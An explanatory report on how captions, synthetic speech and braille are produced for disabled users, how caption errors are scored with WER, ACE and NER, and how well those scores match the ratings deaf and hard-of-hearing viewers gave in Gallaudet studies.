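# Errors in AI-Generated Captions, Text-to-Speech and Braille: What Disabled Users Encounter and How It Is Measured

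## How do computers produce captions, synthetic speech and braille, and who depends on them?

Captions, synthetic speech and braille help people who cannot take in or produce language in its usual form. Captions show spoken words as text for people who are deaf or hard of hearing (DHH). Text-to-speech software (TTS) reads writing aloud in an artificial voice, mostly for people who are blind. Braille represents print as raised dots that people read with their fingers. For a long time, trained people did most of this work. Stenographers wrote captions, narrators recorded books, and transcribers produced braille. Software now does much of it, increasingly using neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. The software is cheap and quick, but it makes mistakes. Researchers usually count these by comparing the output with a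 text that people accept as correct. The most common measure for captions, the word error rate, is roughly the share of words that are wrong.

### Captions, live and prerecorded

Captioners have time to revise their captions when a programme is prerecorded. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) describes this offline captioning as work in several passes, during which the captioner can adjust the pacing, place the text, label the speakers and remove errors. Viewers in the United States usually see the result as pop-on captions, which appear and disappear a few lines at a time, in sync with the sound.

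A live captioner must write while people are still talking. American broadcasters almost always show live captions in the roll-up style, in which lines scroll through a fixed part of the screen, often word by word. The captioner doesn't have to time each line, but the text appears late. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, put the typical delay on American live television at 7 to 12 seconds, so the picture can change before the words appear.

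Ordinary typing is far too slow for live captioning because speech can be up to ten times faster. Until the mid-2010s, according to Thompson and colleagues, American live captions therefore came from one of three sources. Stenographers, trained much like court reporters, pressed several keys at once on a special keyboard to write a syllable or a whole word. Respeakers listened to the programme and repeated it clearly, with spoken punctuation, to automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, which turns speech into text. Newsrooms could also feed the newsreader's script straight into the captions, which worked as long as everyone kept to the script.

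Over the past decade, broadcasters have increasingly replaced stenographers and respeakers with automatic speech recognition (ASR) that transcribes the programme's audio directly, and many viewers have complained. ASR is clearly faster, however. Thompson and colleagues used an average delay of two seconds to imitate a typical live ASR system, which is much shorter than the usual broadcast lag.

Live captioning for lectures and meetings is called communication access real-time translation, or CART. It also relies on stenographers or respeakers, who are scarce and expensive. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried a cheaper arrangement in which untrained people correct the ASR text as it appears. Sixty volunteers, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three on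 a ten-minute German science video. The groups reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2% on average. However, a student who corrects captions for a classmate may well miss the lecture. Although the recording was easy, with a single professional speaker and clear pronunciation, more than half of the volunteers reported that they could not follow the content at all while editing. On questions about the video, the volunteers averaged 4 correct answers, compared with 5.5 for people who had only watched it.

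Captions also differ from speech on purpose. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues note that television guidelines assume deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers read 140 words a minute, while hearing viewers keep up with speech at 170. Professional captioners close that gap by paraphrasing and cutting repetition. A word missing from a caption may therefore be an error or a deliberate edit that helped the reader.

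### From sound to words

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), describes the first machine that recognised speech, a 1920s toy called Radio Rex. The celluloid dog sprang forward when a sound with energy around 500 hertz, such as the vowel in "Rex", released its spring. Modern ASR makes much finer distinctions, but it still starts by measuring how much energy a sound has at different frequencies.

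Suppose someone says, "We need two bags of flour." The microphone records the air pressure, typically 16,000 times a second. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, about a hundred per second, and computes how strong each band of frequencies is in each slice. The result is a grid of numbers called a spectrogram. Nothing in the grid marks where one word stops and the next begins, because people rarely pause between words.

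A neural network trained on a very large number of recordings paired with transcripts then converts the grid into text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, given the sound and the text so far. Kuhn and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in ASR to "end-to-end" models, in which a single network converts sound to text. Most of these models are transformers, the design also used in chatbots.

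After "We need", the sound fits "two", "to" and "too" equally well, so the software has to use the surrounding words to choose. The end of the sentence poses the same problem, since most English speakers pronounce "flour" and "flower" alike. "Bags of" makes "flour" more likely, perhaps by nine to one. The software usually keeps several candidate sentences and outputs the one with the highest overall probability. This works well for common phrases, but the software can easily replace an unusual name or technical term with a more common word that sounds similar.

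The last step is to turn "we need two bags of flour" into a written sentence, with a capital and a full stop, and possibly with "2" for "two". Some systems use a separate program for this, while in others the main network outputs the punctuation along with the words. Live captioning software can display an early guess and revise it as more sound arrives, so words change while the viewer is reading them. Kuhn and colleagues count this among the distractions of live ASR. Waiting for more context avoids some of these changes but lengthens the delay.

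Captions normally don't show the probabilities, so "flour" looks the same on the screen whether the network gave it 99% or 51%.

### From text to voice

Text-to-speech (TTS) turns text into speech, the reverse of captioning, and the difficulties start well before the system produces any sound. Maas (2022), in *Text-to-Speech. Text Normalization. Prosody*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, uses the sentence "PG&E will file schedules on April 20" to show the two classic stages: analyzing the text, then producing a sound wave.

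Text analysis begins with normalisation, which replaces everything that is not an ordinary word with words a voice can pronounce. "PG&E", a Californian energy company, becomes "P G and E". The "20" in "April 20" should become "twentieth", but in "20 schedules" it should become "twenty". The textbook *Text-to-Speech Synthesis* treats normalisation as resolving ambiguity. Often only one reading is right, but numbers and dates may allow several, such as "April twentieth" and "April the twentieth".

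Next, the software must find each word's pronunciation. A dictionary can supply the common ones, and letter-to-sound rules or a trained model cover the rest, including most surnames. "Schedules" begins with "sk" in America and often with "sh" in Britain. A word such as "lead" has two pronunciations with different meanings, and the spelling doesn't show which is meant. The software must also choose the sentence's rhythm and melody, including where to pause. Many newer systems combine several of these steps in a single network. The ambiguities remain, but it is harder to find which step caused an error.

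Older and newer voices differ in the second stage. The human throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies more than others, through resonances called formants. (The 500 hertz that released the toy dog is close to the lowest formant of the vowel in "Rex".) Moving the tongue and lips shifts the formants, which is largely what makes "ee" sound different from "ah". A formant voice imitates this process by generating a buzz or a hiss and filtering it through calculated resonances, which follow rules for each speech sound and for the transitions between sounds. The output contains no recorded speech. The voice sounds mechanical, but it needs little computing power, responds almost at once and pronounces the same input the same way every time.

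A neural voice comes from a network trained on recorded speech. Typically, this network predicts a spectrogram from the text, and a second network turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. The voice can reproduce a real speaker's breath and intonation, and this is the kind of synthetic speech most sighted people now know.

According to *The State of Modern AI Text To Speech Systems* (2026), a blog post that Colin Howard forwarded to a mailing list, the text-to-speech (TTS) that most blind people use has not changed in 30 years. This is partly because of how they use it. A screen reader, a program that presents the contents of a screen as speech or braille, has to announce each menu item and keystroke immediately, and experienced listeners often run it very fast. NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows from NV Access, is widely used. Reading a novel places different demands on a voice, and neural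 voices are starting to be used for this kind of reading. The National Federation of the Blind (2025) announced a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs to bring neural voices to blind readers of books and newsletters.

### From print to braille

A braille cell has two columns of three dots, each either raised or flat. That gives 2⁶ = 64 patterns, including the blank one used as a space. The other 63 have to represent letters, capitals, digits, punctuation and much else, so most of them have several meanings. The pattern ⠋ is the letter "f", but it means 6 after a number sign, and the word "from" when it stands alone in contracted braille. The pattern ⠦ can be a question mark, an opening quotation mark or the word "his".

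Uncontracted braille, or Grade 1, spells words out letter by letter. Contracted braille, or Grade 2, adds short signs for common words and groups of letters. AFB, the American Foundation for the Blind, counts 180 of these contractions. The reference work for English is ICEB's *The Rules of Unified English Braille* (2024), from the International Council on English Braille. One of its examples is the sentence "That is quite fair and very just", which looks like this in the two grades:

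| Print | That | is | quite | fair | and | very | just. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontracted | ⠠⠞⠓⠁⠞ | ⠊⠎ | ⠟⠥⠊⠞⠑ | ⠋⠁⠊⠗ | ⠁⠝⠙ | ⠧⠑⠗⠽ | ⠚⠥⠎⠞⠲ |
| Contracted | ⠠⠞ | ⠊⠎ | ⠟ | ⠋⠁⠊⠗ | ⠯ | ⠧ | ⠚⠲ |

Counting spaces, the first version takes 34 cells and the second takes 19. The opening ⠠ marks a capital. In the second version, "that", "quite", "very" and "just" are each shortened to their first letter, "and" has its own sign, and "is" and "fair" are still spelled out.

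Contractions can make errors harder to notice. *Learning to Read Braille* (2026), a paper on AI models that transcribe pictures of braille, points out that a lone "c" means "can" in contracted braille. A lone "d" means "do", and the two letters differ by a single dot. One stray dot can therefore turn "you can" into "you do", which is still grammatical English. In uncontracted braille, the same stray dot produces "you dan", an obvious mistake.

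These examples use Unified English Braille (UEB). Its sponsors ratified it in 2004, and ICEB's *Unified English Braille (UEB)* lists 25 countries that use it. The United States made it the main code for general reading in 2016. UEB covers every subject except music, but for mathematics many Americans still use the older Nemeth Code, created by the blind mathematician Abraham Nemeth. Some cells have different meanings in the two codes. For example, ⠬ is a plus sign in Nemeth Code and the letters "ing" in contracted UEB, so a program that assumes the wrong code will mistranslate correct braille.

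Programmers began to automate conversion to braille in the 1960s, and the first commercial product for literary braille appeared in 1975. In *Braille Becomes Electric*, Sullivan, writing as the head of Duxbury Systems, which makes such software, compares much of it to a word processor's search-and-replace function. The hard part is stating when a replacement applies. Under the older American code, "do" became "d" when it was the verb but not when it was the musical note. Programmers assumed it was the verb, which was nearly always right, and left the exceptions to human proofreaders. UEB has since removed this problem by shortening the note too, as ICEB's examples show with "do re mi". Most braille translation still follows written rules, including in Liblouis, the free translator inside many screen readers.

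People read the finished braille on paper or on a device. An embosser is a printer that punches dots into heavy paper. A refreshable braille display forms the cells with small pins that rise and fall. It usually shows one line at a time and changes as the reader moves through the text.

### The people who use them

Some deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) viewers rely on captions alone, while others have some hearing, perhaps with a hearing aid or cochlear implant, and use captions to fill in what they miss. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues report that many deaf people read English less fluently than their hearing peers. They also have to look back and forth between the captions and the picture. Hearing people read captions too, for instance in noisy bars and airports, but they can usually manage without them.

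Blind people often use both speech and braille, choosing between them according to the task and what they have learned. Contracted braille is the norm for books. AFB notes that adults who have recently lost their sight often start with uncontracted braille and use it to label things in the kitchen. For a deafblind person who can neither hear speech nor see a screen, a braille display may be the only way to use a website or follow a live conversation. If that person follows a meeting through automatic captions, the words are converted twice, from speech to print and from print to braille, and errors in the captions carry over into the braille.

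People with dyslexia commonly listen to TTS while looking at the page. They have the original text in front of them, but they use the voice because print is slow or tiring to decode. People who cannot speak, for example because of cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease, may type or select words for a device to say aloud. They know what they meant and can often hear when the device mispronounces a name, but the listener may misunderstand, and the user then has to compose another sentence to correct the mistake.

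Most of the others cannot check the output against the original. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues observe that caption readers have no objective text to judge by, because they do not know what the speaker meant to say. If a phrase looks odd, the reader has to work out from context whether the speaker misspoke, the captions are wrong or the reader misunderstood. People with some hearing are better able to judge, and the same paper cites a BBC study in which viewers who used their hearing tolerated far fewer errors and much less delay. A blind listener can have the screen reader spell out a word, but will only think to do so if something sounds wrong. Most readers will notice the mistake in "We need two bags of flower", but if the captions change "two" to "ten", a deaf baker has no reason to question "We need ten bags of flour".

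## How are caption errors counted?

If someone says "We need two bags of flour", the captions "We need two bags of flower" and "We need ten bags of flour" each have one wrong word out of six. They get the same word error rate (WER), although only the second is likely to mislead a reader. Other scores give more weight to errors that change the meaning, but they take more work to calculate.

### Word error rate

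To calculate WER, a program compares the captions with the accepted text, called the reference transcript, and counts three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. N is the number of words in the reference transcript.

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a nurse says, "Do not take the tablets before your scan", which is eight words long, and two systems caption it:

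- Caption A: "do take the tablets before your scan"
- Caption B: "do not take tablets before the scan"

Caption A has one deletion, "not", so its WER is 1/8, or 12.5%. Caption B has one deletion, "the", and one substitution, "the" where the nurse said "your", so its WER is 2/8, or 25%. Caption B has twice the error rate, although it gives the patient the right instruction and caption A gives the opposite one.

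The program lines up the two texts in the way that needs the fewest changes to turn one into the other. Researchers call this number of changes the Levenshtein distance. Comparing the words by position would find seven errors in caption A instead of one, because every word after the missing "not" has moved up one place.

To find the smallest number of errors, the program fills in a grid with the reference words down the side and the caption words along the top. Each cell holds the fewest changes needed to turn the reference up to that row into the caption up to that column. The program can reach a cell by skipping a reference word (a deletion, which adds 1), skipping a caption word (an insertion, which adds 1) or pairing the two words, which adds nothing if they match and 1 if they don't (a substitution). It keeps the option with the lowest total. The last cell holds the total for the whole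 caption, and the path to that cell shows which errors were counted.

A single mishearing can produce several errors. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) gives the example of "there is the fence now", which was captioned as "Darius defense now". This counts as two substitutions and two deletions in five words, a WER of 80%. WER can exceed 100%. If someone says "No" and the caption reads "I know", there are two errors for one spoken word, so the WER is 200%. For languages such as Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead of words and call the result the character error rate.

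The calculation takes almost no work, but people have to produce or check the reference transcript. Thompson and colleagues obtained theirs from a captioning company, and trained evaluators then corrected it. Once a reference exists, researchers can use it to score any number of systems.

### Numbers, spellings and compound words

Before counting errors, researchers usually normalise the captions and the reference text, removing differences they don't consider errors. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, the broadcast captions for a clip had "30 million views on TikTok" and the automatic captions had "thirty million views on tick tock". If the reference uses the broadcast wording, the automatic captions have three errors, one for "thirty" and two for "tick tock". Writing all numbers the same way removes the first error. Similar rules can match "colour" with "color" or "it's" with "it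 is". Most programs also delete punctuation and ignore capital letters.

In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They used two speech recognisers, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, to transcribe recordings in 52 languages, and scored the same 691,648 transcriptions in three ways. The average WER across languages was 43.4% with the popular scoring program JiWER, 39.6% with the more thorough rules that come with Whisper, and 35.7% with their own program, OpenWER. In one language, the OpenWER score was 41 percentage points lower than the JiWER score. Because the transcriptions were identical, the lower scores would not have made them any more useful to a deaf reader. A company's WER is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also states how it normalised the text.

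Compound words explain part of the difference. If the reference has "set up" and the caption has "setup", an ordinary WER program counts a substitution and a deletion. OpenWER joins neighbouring words when the result matches the other text. This lowered the average WER over all transcriptions from 27.7% to 25.3%, with almost no effect in some languages and reductions of up to 20% in others. The method also hides some real mistakes, since "setup" is a noun and "set up" is a verb. Rules for numbers can also introduce errors. Most of the detailed rules are for English, which can make recognisers look worse in other languages than they are.

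OpenWER scores punctuation and capitals separately, and keeps them in the text while it lines up the words. To demonstrate this, Kuhn and Zimmermann ran ten speech recognisers on 1,000 English recordings in December 2024. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better.

| Recogniser | WER | Punctuation errors | Capitalisation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 8.8 | 21.1 | 9.8 |
| AssemblyAI | 10.3 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
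| AWS | 11.1 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Google | 11.1 | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| Microsoft | 12.7 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| Whisper | 12.9 | 21.6 | 9.2 |
| Deepgram | 20.3 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| IBM | 22.0 | 98.3 | 83.5 |
| Rev AI | 24.7 | 29.0 | 14.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 25.1 | 13.0 | 4.6 |

Deepgram and IBM are less than two points apart on WER, but IBM got almost all of the punctuation wrong, probably because it produced hardly any. Speechmatics had the best WER but nearly twice the punctuation error rate of AWS. SeamlessM4T had the worst WER but the second-best punctuation. Kuhn and Zimmermann present these results as an illustration of their program because the sample was small. The services have also had two years to change, so the table is more useful for judging WER as a measure than for choosing a recogniser.

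### Giving some errors more weight

The National Center for Accessible Media, at the Boston television station WGBH, surveyed caption users about which errors bother them most and used the answers to build a weighted word error rate. Each type of error, such as a word in the wrong tense, has its own weight. According to Romero-Fresco and Fresno, the developers applied this measure to 20 American news programmes in 2011 and found good accuracy in only 55% of them.

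The weighted score has since become hard to use. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues explain that Nuance's speech recognition software could once calculate it more or less automatically, but a patent dispute ended that, so people now have to classify the errors by hand. The exact weights were also lost, so Arroyo Chavez and colleagues had to use the severity ratings from the original survey instead.

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf*, looked for a weighting that a computer could work out alone. They cite an argument that WER is well suited to text that someone will correct by typing, because each error is one correction to make. People who read live captions have to understand them as they stand. Some research suggests that many deaf readers do this by picking out the key words and skipping those they can predict.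 The score that Kafle and Huenerfauth designed, Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE), therefore gives each error an impact between 0 and 1:

impact = 0.65 × importance + 0.35 × semantic distance

Importance depends on how hard the correct word is to guess from the words on either side. A language model trained on conversations and talks uses those words to generate 20 candidates. In "The ___ was barking at the mailman", "dog" is far more likely than any other word, so the importance is low. In "The meeting is scheduled on ___", many words are about equally likely, so the importance is high. Importance is the entropy of the candidates' probabilities, −Σ p log p, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

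Semantic distance is the difference in meaning between the correct word and the word in the caption. ACE measures it with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. "Request" is close to "requested", while "launch" is far from "college".

The score for a whole sentence depends mostly on its worst error:

ACE = largest impact / (log N − log n)

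Here N is again the number of words in the reference, and n is the number of errors. As with WER, a lower score is better. More errors raise the score, and a longer sentence lowers it because readers have more context. In one example, a caption changed "lead recruiter" to "relief worker" and "teams" to "chains", and left out two other words. Another caption of the same sentence left out five small words, such as "on" and "we". Both captions had a WER of 25%, but the first had an ACE score of 0.65 and the second had a score of 0.28.

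Kafle and Huenerfauth tested ACE with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, mostly young adults from around their university in Rochester, New York. The participants saw 45 pairs of captions with the correct text above them, and rated each caption on a ten-level scale from "useless" to "useful". The two captions in each pair had the same WER but different ACE scores. Participants rated the captions with the better ACE score a median of 2.5 levels higher. Across all captions, the ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with ACE and only 0.11 with WER, where 1 is a perfect match.

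This comparison favored ACE because the researchers chose pairs with clearly different ACE scores but kept WER between 25% and 30%, so WER could hardly have predicted the ratings. Later studies of television captions found weaker correlations for ACE's successor. The experiment still shows that captions with similar WER can differ greatly in how useful people find them.

ACE may also fail on the nurse's sentence. A missing word has no replacement to compare it with, so ACE sets the semantic distance at 0.05 per letter. "Not" and "the" have three letters each, so both get 0.15, even though removing "not" reverses the instruction. ACE also gives less importance to predictable words, on the assumption that readers can fill them in, and "not" is fairly easy to guess between "do" and "take". But readers have to notice that a word is missing, and "do take the tablets" looks complete. Because caption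 B has two errors, caption A gets the worse score only if the missing "not" has more than one and a half times the impact of caption B's worst error.

The second version, ACE2, appeared in 2019 and estimates importance with a neural network, which can use more of the context. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues point out that both versions work on single sentences and were designed for meetings and classrooms. For a television clip, someone has to match the caption sentences to the reference sentences by hand, which is difficult if the captioner has paraphrased or skipped some. The researchers then average the scores. If the nurse's sentence were one of twenty, it would count for a twentieth of the result, however dangerous the error.

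### The NER model

Pablo Romero-Fresco and Juan Martínez developed the NER model for respeakers, who often shorten what they hear. It relies on human judgement:

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E stands for edition errors, which result from the captioner's choices, such as leaving out something important. R stands for recognition errors, in which the software has misrecognised a word. A trained evaluator also grades each error by its severity. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen (2025), in *Fit for What Purpose?*, give these weights, which apply to both kinds of error:

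- **Minor (0.25):** the reader can still understand the caption.
- **Standard (0.5):** the error confuses the reader or loses information.
- **Serious (1):** the caption gives false information that the reader could believe.

A change that loses no information is a "correct edition" and brings no deduction. Writing "flower" for "flour" would normally be a minor error, and "ten bags" for "two bags" a serious one. Captions A and B of the nurse's sentence each have seven words. Caption A's missing "not" is a serious error, so it scores (7 − 1) / 7 × 100, or 85.7. An evaluator would probably accept both changes in caption B as correct editions and score it 100, so NER ranks the two captions in the right order.

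The usual pass mark is 98, which regulators in several countries have adopted. Romero-Fresco and Fresno list higher grades of "good" from 98.5, "very good" from 99 and "excellent" from 99.5. If 100 words of captions contain one serious error and four minor ones, the evaluator subtracts 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and the captions pass with exactly 98. They would also pass with eight misplaced commas or two believable falsehoods. A single error has little effect on the score of a longer text. If caption A were part of 1,000 otherwise perfect words, the text would score 99.9, which is "excellent". The number of serious errors can therefore be more informative than the overall score.

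Publications also differ on what N includes. GALMA, the media accessibility research group that Romero-Fresco belongs to, describes N as the number of words in the respoken text. *Comparison and Adaptation of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Quality Assessment of Re-Speaking* (2016) states that N usually includes punctuation marks too. If the 100 words above came with 12 punctuation marks, counting them would raise the score from 98 to 98.2.

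Whether evaluators count punctuation errors matters more. Romero-Fresco and Fresno scored automatic captions that Microsoft and Google software produced for the British broadcaster Sky in 2018. The average was 95.7 with punctuation errors counted and 97.3 without them. Respeakers averaged 97 on the same programmes, so the software's first score was below theirs and its second was slightly above. *Speech-to-text Recognition for the Creation of Subtitles in Basque* (Tamayo and Ros-Abaurrea, 2024) reports a similar rise for automatic captions of Basque television news, from 94.63 to 96.09, which is still below the pass mark.

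Most punctuation errors are harmless, but some change the meaning. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen found one in captions from Lexi, an automatic system, which turned "Talk to her. In school, I hated it" into "talk to her in school. I hated it". The caption places the conversation at school, but the WER is zero because every word is correct.

Counting speaker-label errors can also change whether captions pass. Lexi's English captions averaged 99.03 when the evaluators ignored mistakes about who was speaking, and 98.56 when they counted them. The score for a primary school science lesson fell from 99.01 to 97.9, below the pass mark. The evaluators classed most of the speaker mistakes as minor, but Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen think many could have been classed as standard errors, which would have lowered the scores further.

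### What the scores leave out

Thompson and colleagues calculated WER, ACE2 and NER for the broadcast captions and automatic captions of 70 American television clips. For one news clip, the WER was 27.9% for the broadcast captions and 4.7% for the automatic captions. The automatic captions also had the better ACE2 score, 0.15 against 0.63. But the broadcast captions passed on NER with 98.06, while the automatic captions failed with 96.97.

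The scores can disagree this much partly because they don't count the same things:

| Score | Punctuation | Speaker labels and sounds | Delay | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | No | No | No | Prepare a reference transcript |
| ACE2 | No | No | No | Prepare a reference transcript and match the sentences |
| NER | Usually | Usually | No | Prepare a transcript, match the texts, check the video and grade every error |

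The automatic captions in the study often lost NER points for missing speaker labels, incorrect punctuation and incorrect sound descriptions. In another clip, the broadcast captions had a WER of zero but a NER score of 98.63, so all their errors were of kinds that WER doesn't count. Thompson and colleagues removed sound descriptions before calculating WER because there is often no single correct wording. One captioner might write "[rock music]" and another might name the song, and it is hard to check automatically whether both are acceptable.

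NER scores also depend on local expectations. The evaluators in this study followed American captioning guidelines from 2008, when stenographers set the standard, so their scores aren't directly comparable with European ones.

None of these scores includes delay or reading speed. Captions that appear ten seconds late get the same score as captions with the same text that appear on time. When the British regulator Ofcom commissioned a study of 78,000 live captions between 2013 and 2015, the researchers therefore measured delay and speed separately from accuracy.

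### Using language models to calculate NER

NER takes far more work than the other scores. Evaluators typically transcribe the clip, put the transcript and the captions side by side in a spreadsheet, find every difference and decide how serious it is. *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality* (Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe, 2024) describes NER Buddy, a program that uses language models to do much of this.

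They began by giving OpenAI's GPT models written instructions and examples. In a preliminary test, the program and the human evaluators agreed on the severity of 71% of the errors. It did worse on real Spanish broadcasts, where it counted too many omissions as errors. Even on automatic captions, which leave out much less than respeakers' captions do, it found three times as many errors as people did. The average score it gave was 91.94, compared with 98.23 from the human evaluators. The gap shrank to about half a point on captions from newer recognisers, which contained fewer errors.

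The team then trained GPT-3.5 further on human-scored examples. In three tests, on 40 to 100 minutes of material, its average score differed from the human average by 0.05 to 0.25 points. Human evaluators typically differ by about 0.1 points. The results are encouraging, but an average can look accurate when scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. Small differences also matter near the pass mark. In one test, the human average was 98.13 and the program's was exactly 98.00.

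Some of the remaining problems arose because the model lacked context. A teacher at a whiteboard said she was "not a good drawer", and the captions had "draw". NER Buddy classified this as a serious error, but anyone who could see the whiteboard would have understood. It also penalised captions that left out 87 words of sports commentary, although respeakers often skip such descriptions on purpose so that viewers can watch the game. Newer models that can process images may handle such cases better than GPT-3.5, which worked only with text.

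The program sometimes scored the same captions differently on different runs, but people are inconsistent too. Romero-Fresco and colleagues found that the human scores they used for training were inconsistent because the evaluators had different ideas of what live captions should be. If a caption lacked the comma in "However, he decided to go", some evaluators accepted it as a normal transcription of speech. Others counted a minor error, arguing that people who read English as a second language, including many deaf signers, need standard punctuation. In 2024 the captioning company AI-Media asked the team to help it write common criteria, which they planned to give to both the human evaluators and the program.

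## Do caption scores match what deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers experience?

Caption scores match viewers' opinions fairly well for the captions American broadcasters air with live programmes, but much less well for captions from automatic speech recognition (ASR). The main evidence is Thompson and colleagues' study of 70 television clips, presented in October 2026 at ASSETS, a conference on computing and accessibility. The researchers work at Gallaudet University in Washington, which mainly teaches deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) students, and all but one of the researchers are DHH.

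### The Gallaudet experiment

The team recorded news, financial programmes, sport, talk shows and competitions from live television and cut them into clips of up to two minutes. They prepared four versions of each clip, two with the broadcaster's own captions and two with ASR captions from AppTek, a company that supplies American broadcasters. In each pair, one version had captions in sync with the sound and the other had late captions. The late broadcast captions kept their original delay, which averaged 8.5 seconds, while the late ASR captions ran two seconds behind.

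The survey had 216 participants, 86 of whom took it twice with different clips. Each survey had 16 clips, for a total of 4,832 ratings of caption quality on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how much of each clip they had understood. They could move and resize the captions, replay a clip and turn the sound on or off. About 58% described themselves as deaf and 13% as hearing, and most of the others were hard of hearing or had lost their hearing later in life. Paid online surveys attract impostors, so people who signed up online had to attend a short video interview first.

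The researchers could not find out how each broadcaster had produced its captions. They think people wrote most of them, but some may have come from ASR.

### Similar ratings, different scores

| Captions | Average WER | Average NER | Clips with NER of 98 or more | Quality rating, in sync | Quality rating, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 33.8% | 95.28 | 11 of 70 | 5.09 | 3.66 |
| ASR | 17.2% | 94.34 | 4 of 70 | 5.20 | 4.81 |

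The ASR captions had about half the word error rate (WER) of the broadcast captions. They did slightly worse on NER, a score given by trained evaluators, and few captions of either kind reached the usual pass mark of 98. Viewers saw almost no difference between the two when the captions were in sync, and the gap of about 0.1 points is small enough to be due to chance.

The WER and NER scores for individual clips conflict just as much. The ASR captions had the better WER in 53 of the 70 clips but the better NER score in only 27. One reason is that the broadcast captions often left out long stretches of speech, which WER penalises more heavily than NER.

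Viewers' ratings sometimes matched the scores. In the financial programmes, the average word error rate was 44.6% for the broadcast captions and 9.8% for ASR, and viewers clearly preferred the ASR captions. But they also gave low ratings to sports clips, and none of the scores showed a similar pattern for sport.

A score could overrate one kind of caption and still rank the clips of that kind correctly. Thompson and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between each score and the average ratings of the 70 clips, using the versions with captions in sync. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no match. The correlations for WER and ACE2, which weights errors by importance and meaning, are negative because lower scores are better.

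| Score | Correlation with ratings, broadcast captions | Correlation with ratings, ASR captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.687 | −0.390 |
| ACE2 | −0.631 | −0.291 |
| NER | 0.647 | 0.383 |

Based on the squared correlations, 47% of the variation in viewers' ratings goes along with WER for broadcast captions, but only 15% does for ASR captions. NER takes far more work than WER but was no better at predicting their ratings.

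Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of these scores is "technology-neutral". A neutral score would give similar results to captions that viewers like equally, but WER makes ASR captions look much better than viewers found them. ACE2 also overrates them, though by less, and NER slightly underrates them. A neutral score would also separate good captions from bad ones equally well whatever their source, which none of the three does. The researchers had not expected this, since WER and ACE2 were both developed with ASR in mind. The lack of neutrality matters because some regulators apply one pass mark to every kind of live caption.

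### Checking the weaker correlations

The lower correlations for ASR need a closer look because a correlation depends partly on how much the scores vary. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, illustrate this with university entrance exams. A university knows the later grades only of the applicants it admitted, who all did well in the exam. Among those students, exam results predict grades less well than they would among all applicants.

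Something similar may have happened with WER. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 12.7 points for the ASR captions and 18.0 for the broadcast captions. Psychologists often correct for such differences with a formula by Thorndike:

corrected correlation = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the observed correlation, and u is the wider spread divided by the narrower one, or 18.0 / 12.7 = 1.42. Ignoring the minus sign, a correlation of 0.39 becomes 0.55 / 1.07, or about 0.51. This calculation was done for this report and is not in the Gallaudet study. The correction closes roughly two fifths of the gap between 0.39 and 0.69. With only 70 clips, chance could plausibly account for the rest.

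The same correction does less for ACE2, raising its correlation for ASR captions from 0.29 to 0.38, compared with 0.63 for broadcast captions. It lowers NER's correlation from 0.38 to 0.33, because NER scores varied more for the ASR captions (standard deviation 3.69) than for the broadcast captions (3.15). A narrow range of scores may therefore explain much of WER's weak correlation for ASR captions, but it cannot explain NER's.

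The formula assumes that ratings fall in a straight line as errors increase, and that they scatter equally around that line at every error level. It also needs a suitable comparison group. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes finding one as the main problem when researchers apply such corrections to job applicants. The same problem arises here because ASR captions are not a selection from the broadcast captions. The broadcast captions' spread is a convenient standard, but a different standard would give a different result.

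The ratings are also imprecise. Each version of a clip had about 17 ratings, often with a standard deviation of 1.5 points or more, so the average for a clip could easily be off by 0.4 points. If the ASR captions differed little in quality from clip to clip, this error would hide more of the differences between them and lower all three correlations.

All the ASR captions came from one company, and another company's captions might have given different figures. Thompson and colleagues argue that their criticism of the scores still holds, because a neutral score would have to work for captions from every source.

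### Complaints about accurate captions

An earlier Gallaudet study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues raised the question of whether viewers can judge captions reliably. It began with a pilot in which 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched 20 short clips without sound. Sixteen had their original live captions, including the delay. The other four had professional offline captions from Rev.com, which claims 99% accuracy.

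The live captions were rated 3.09 out of 7 on average. The professional captions averaged only 5.28, and the worst-rated professional clip was rated no higher than the best-rated live one. For two of the four professional clips, half the participants reported noticing errors.

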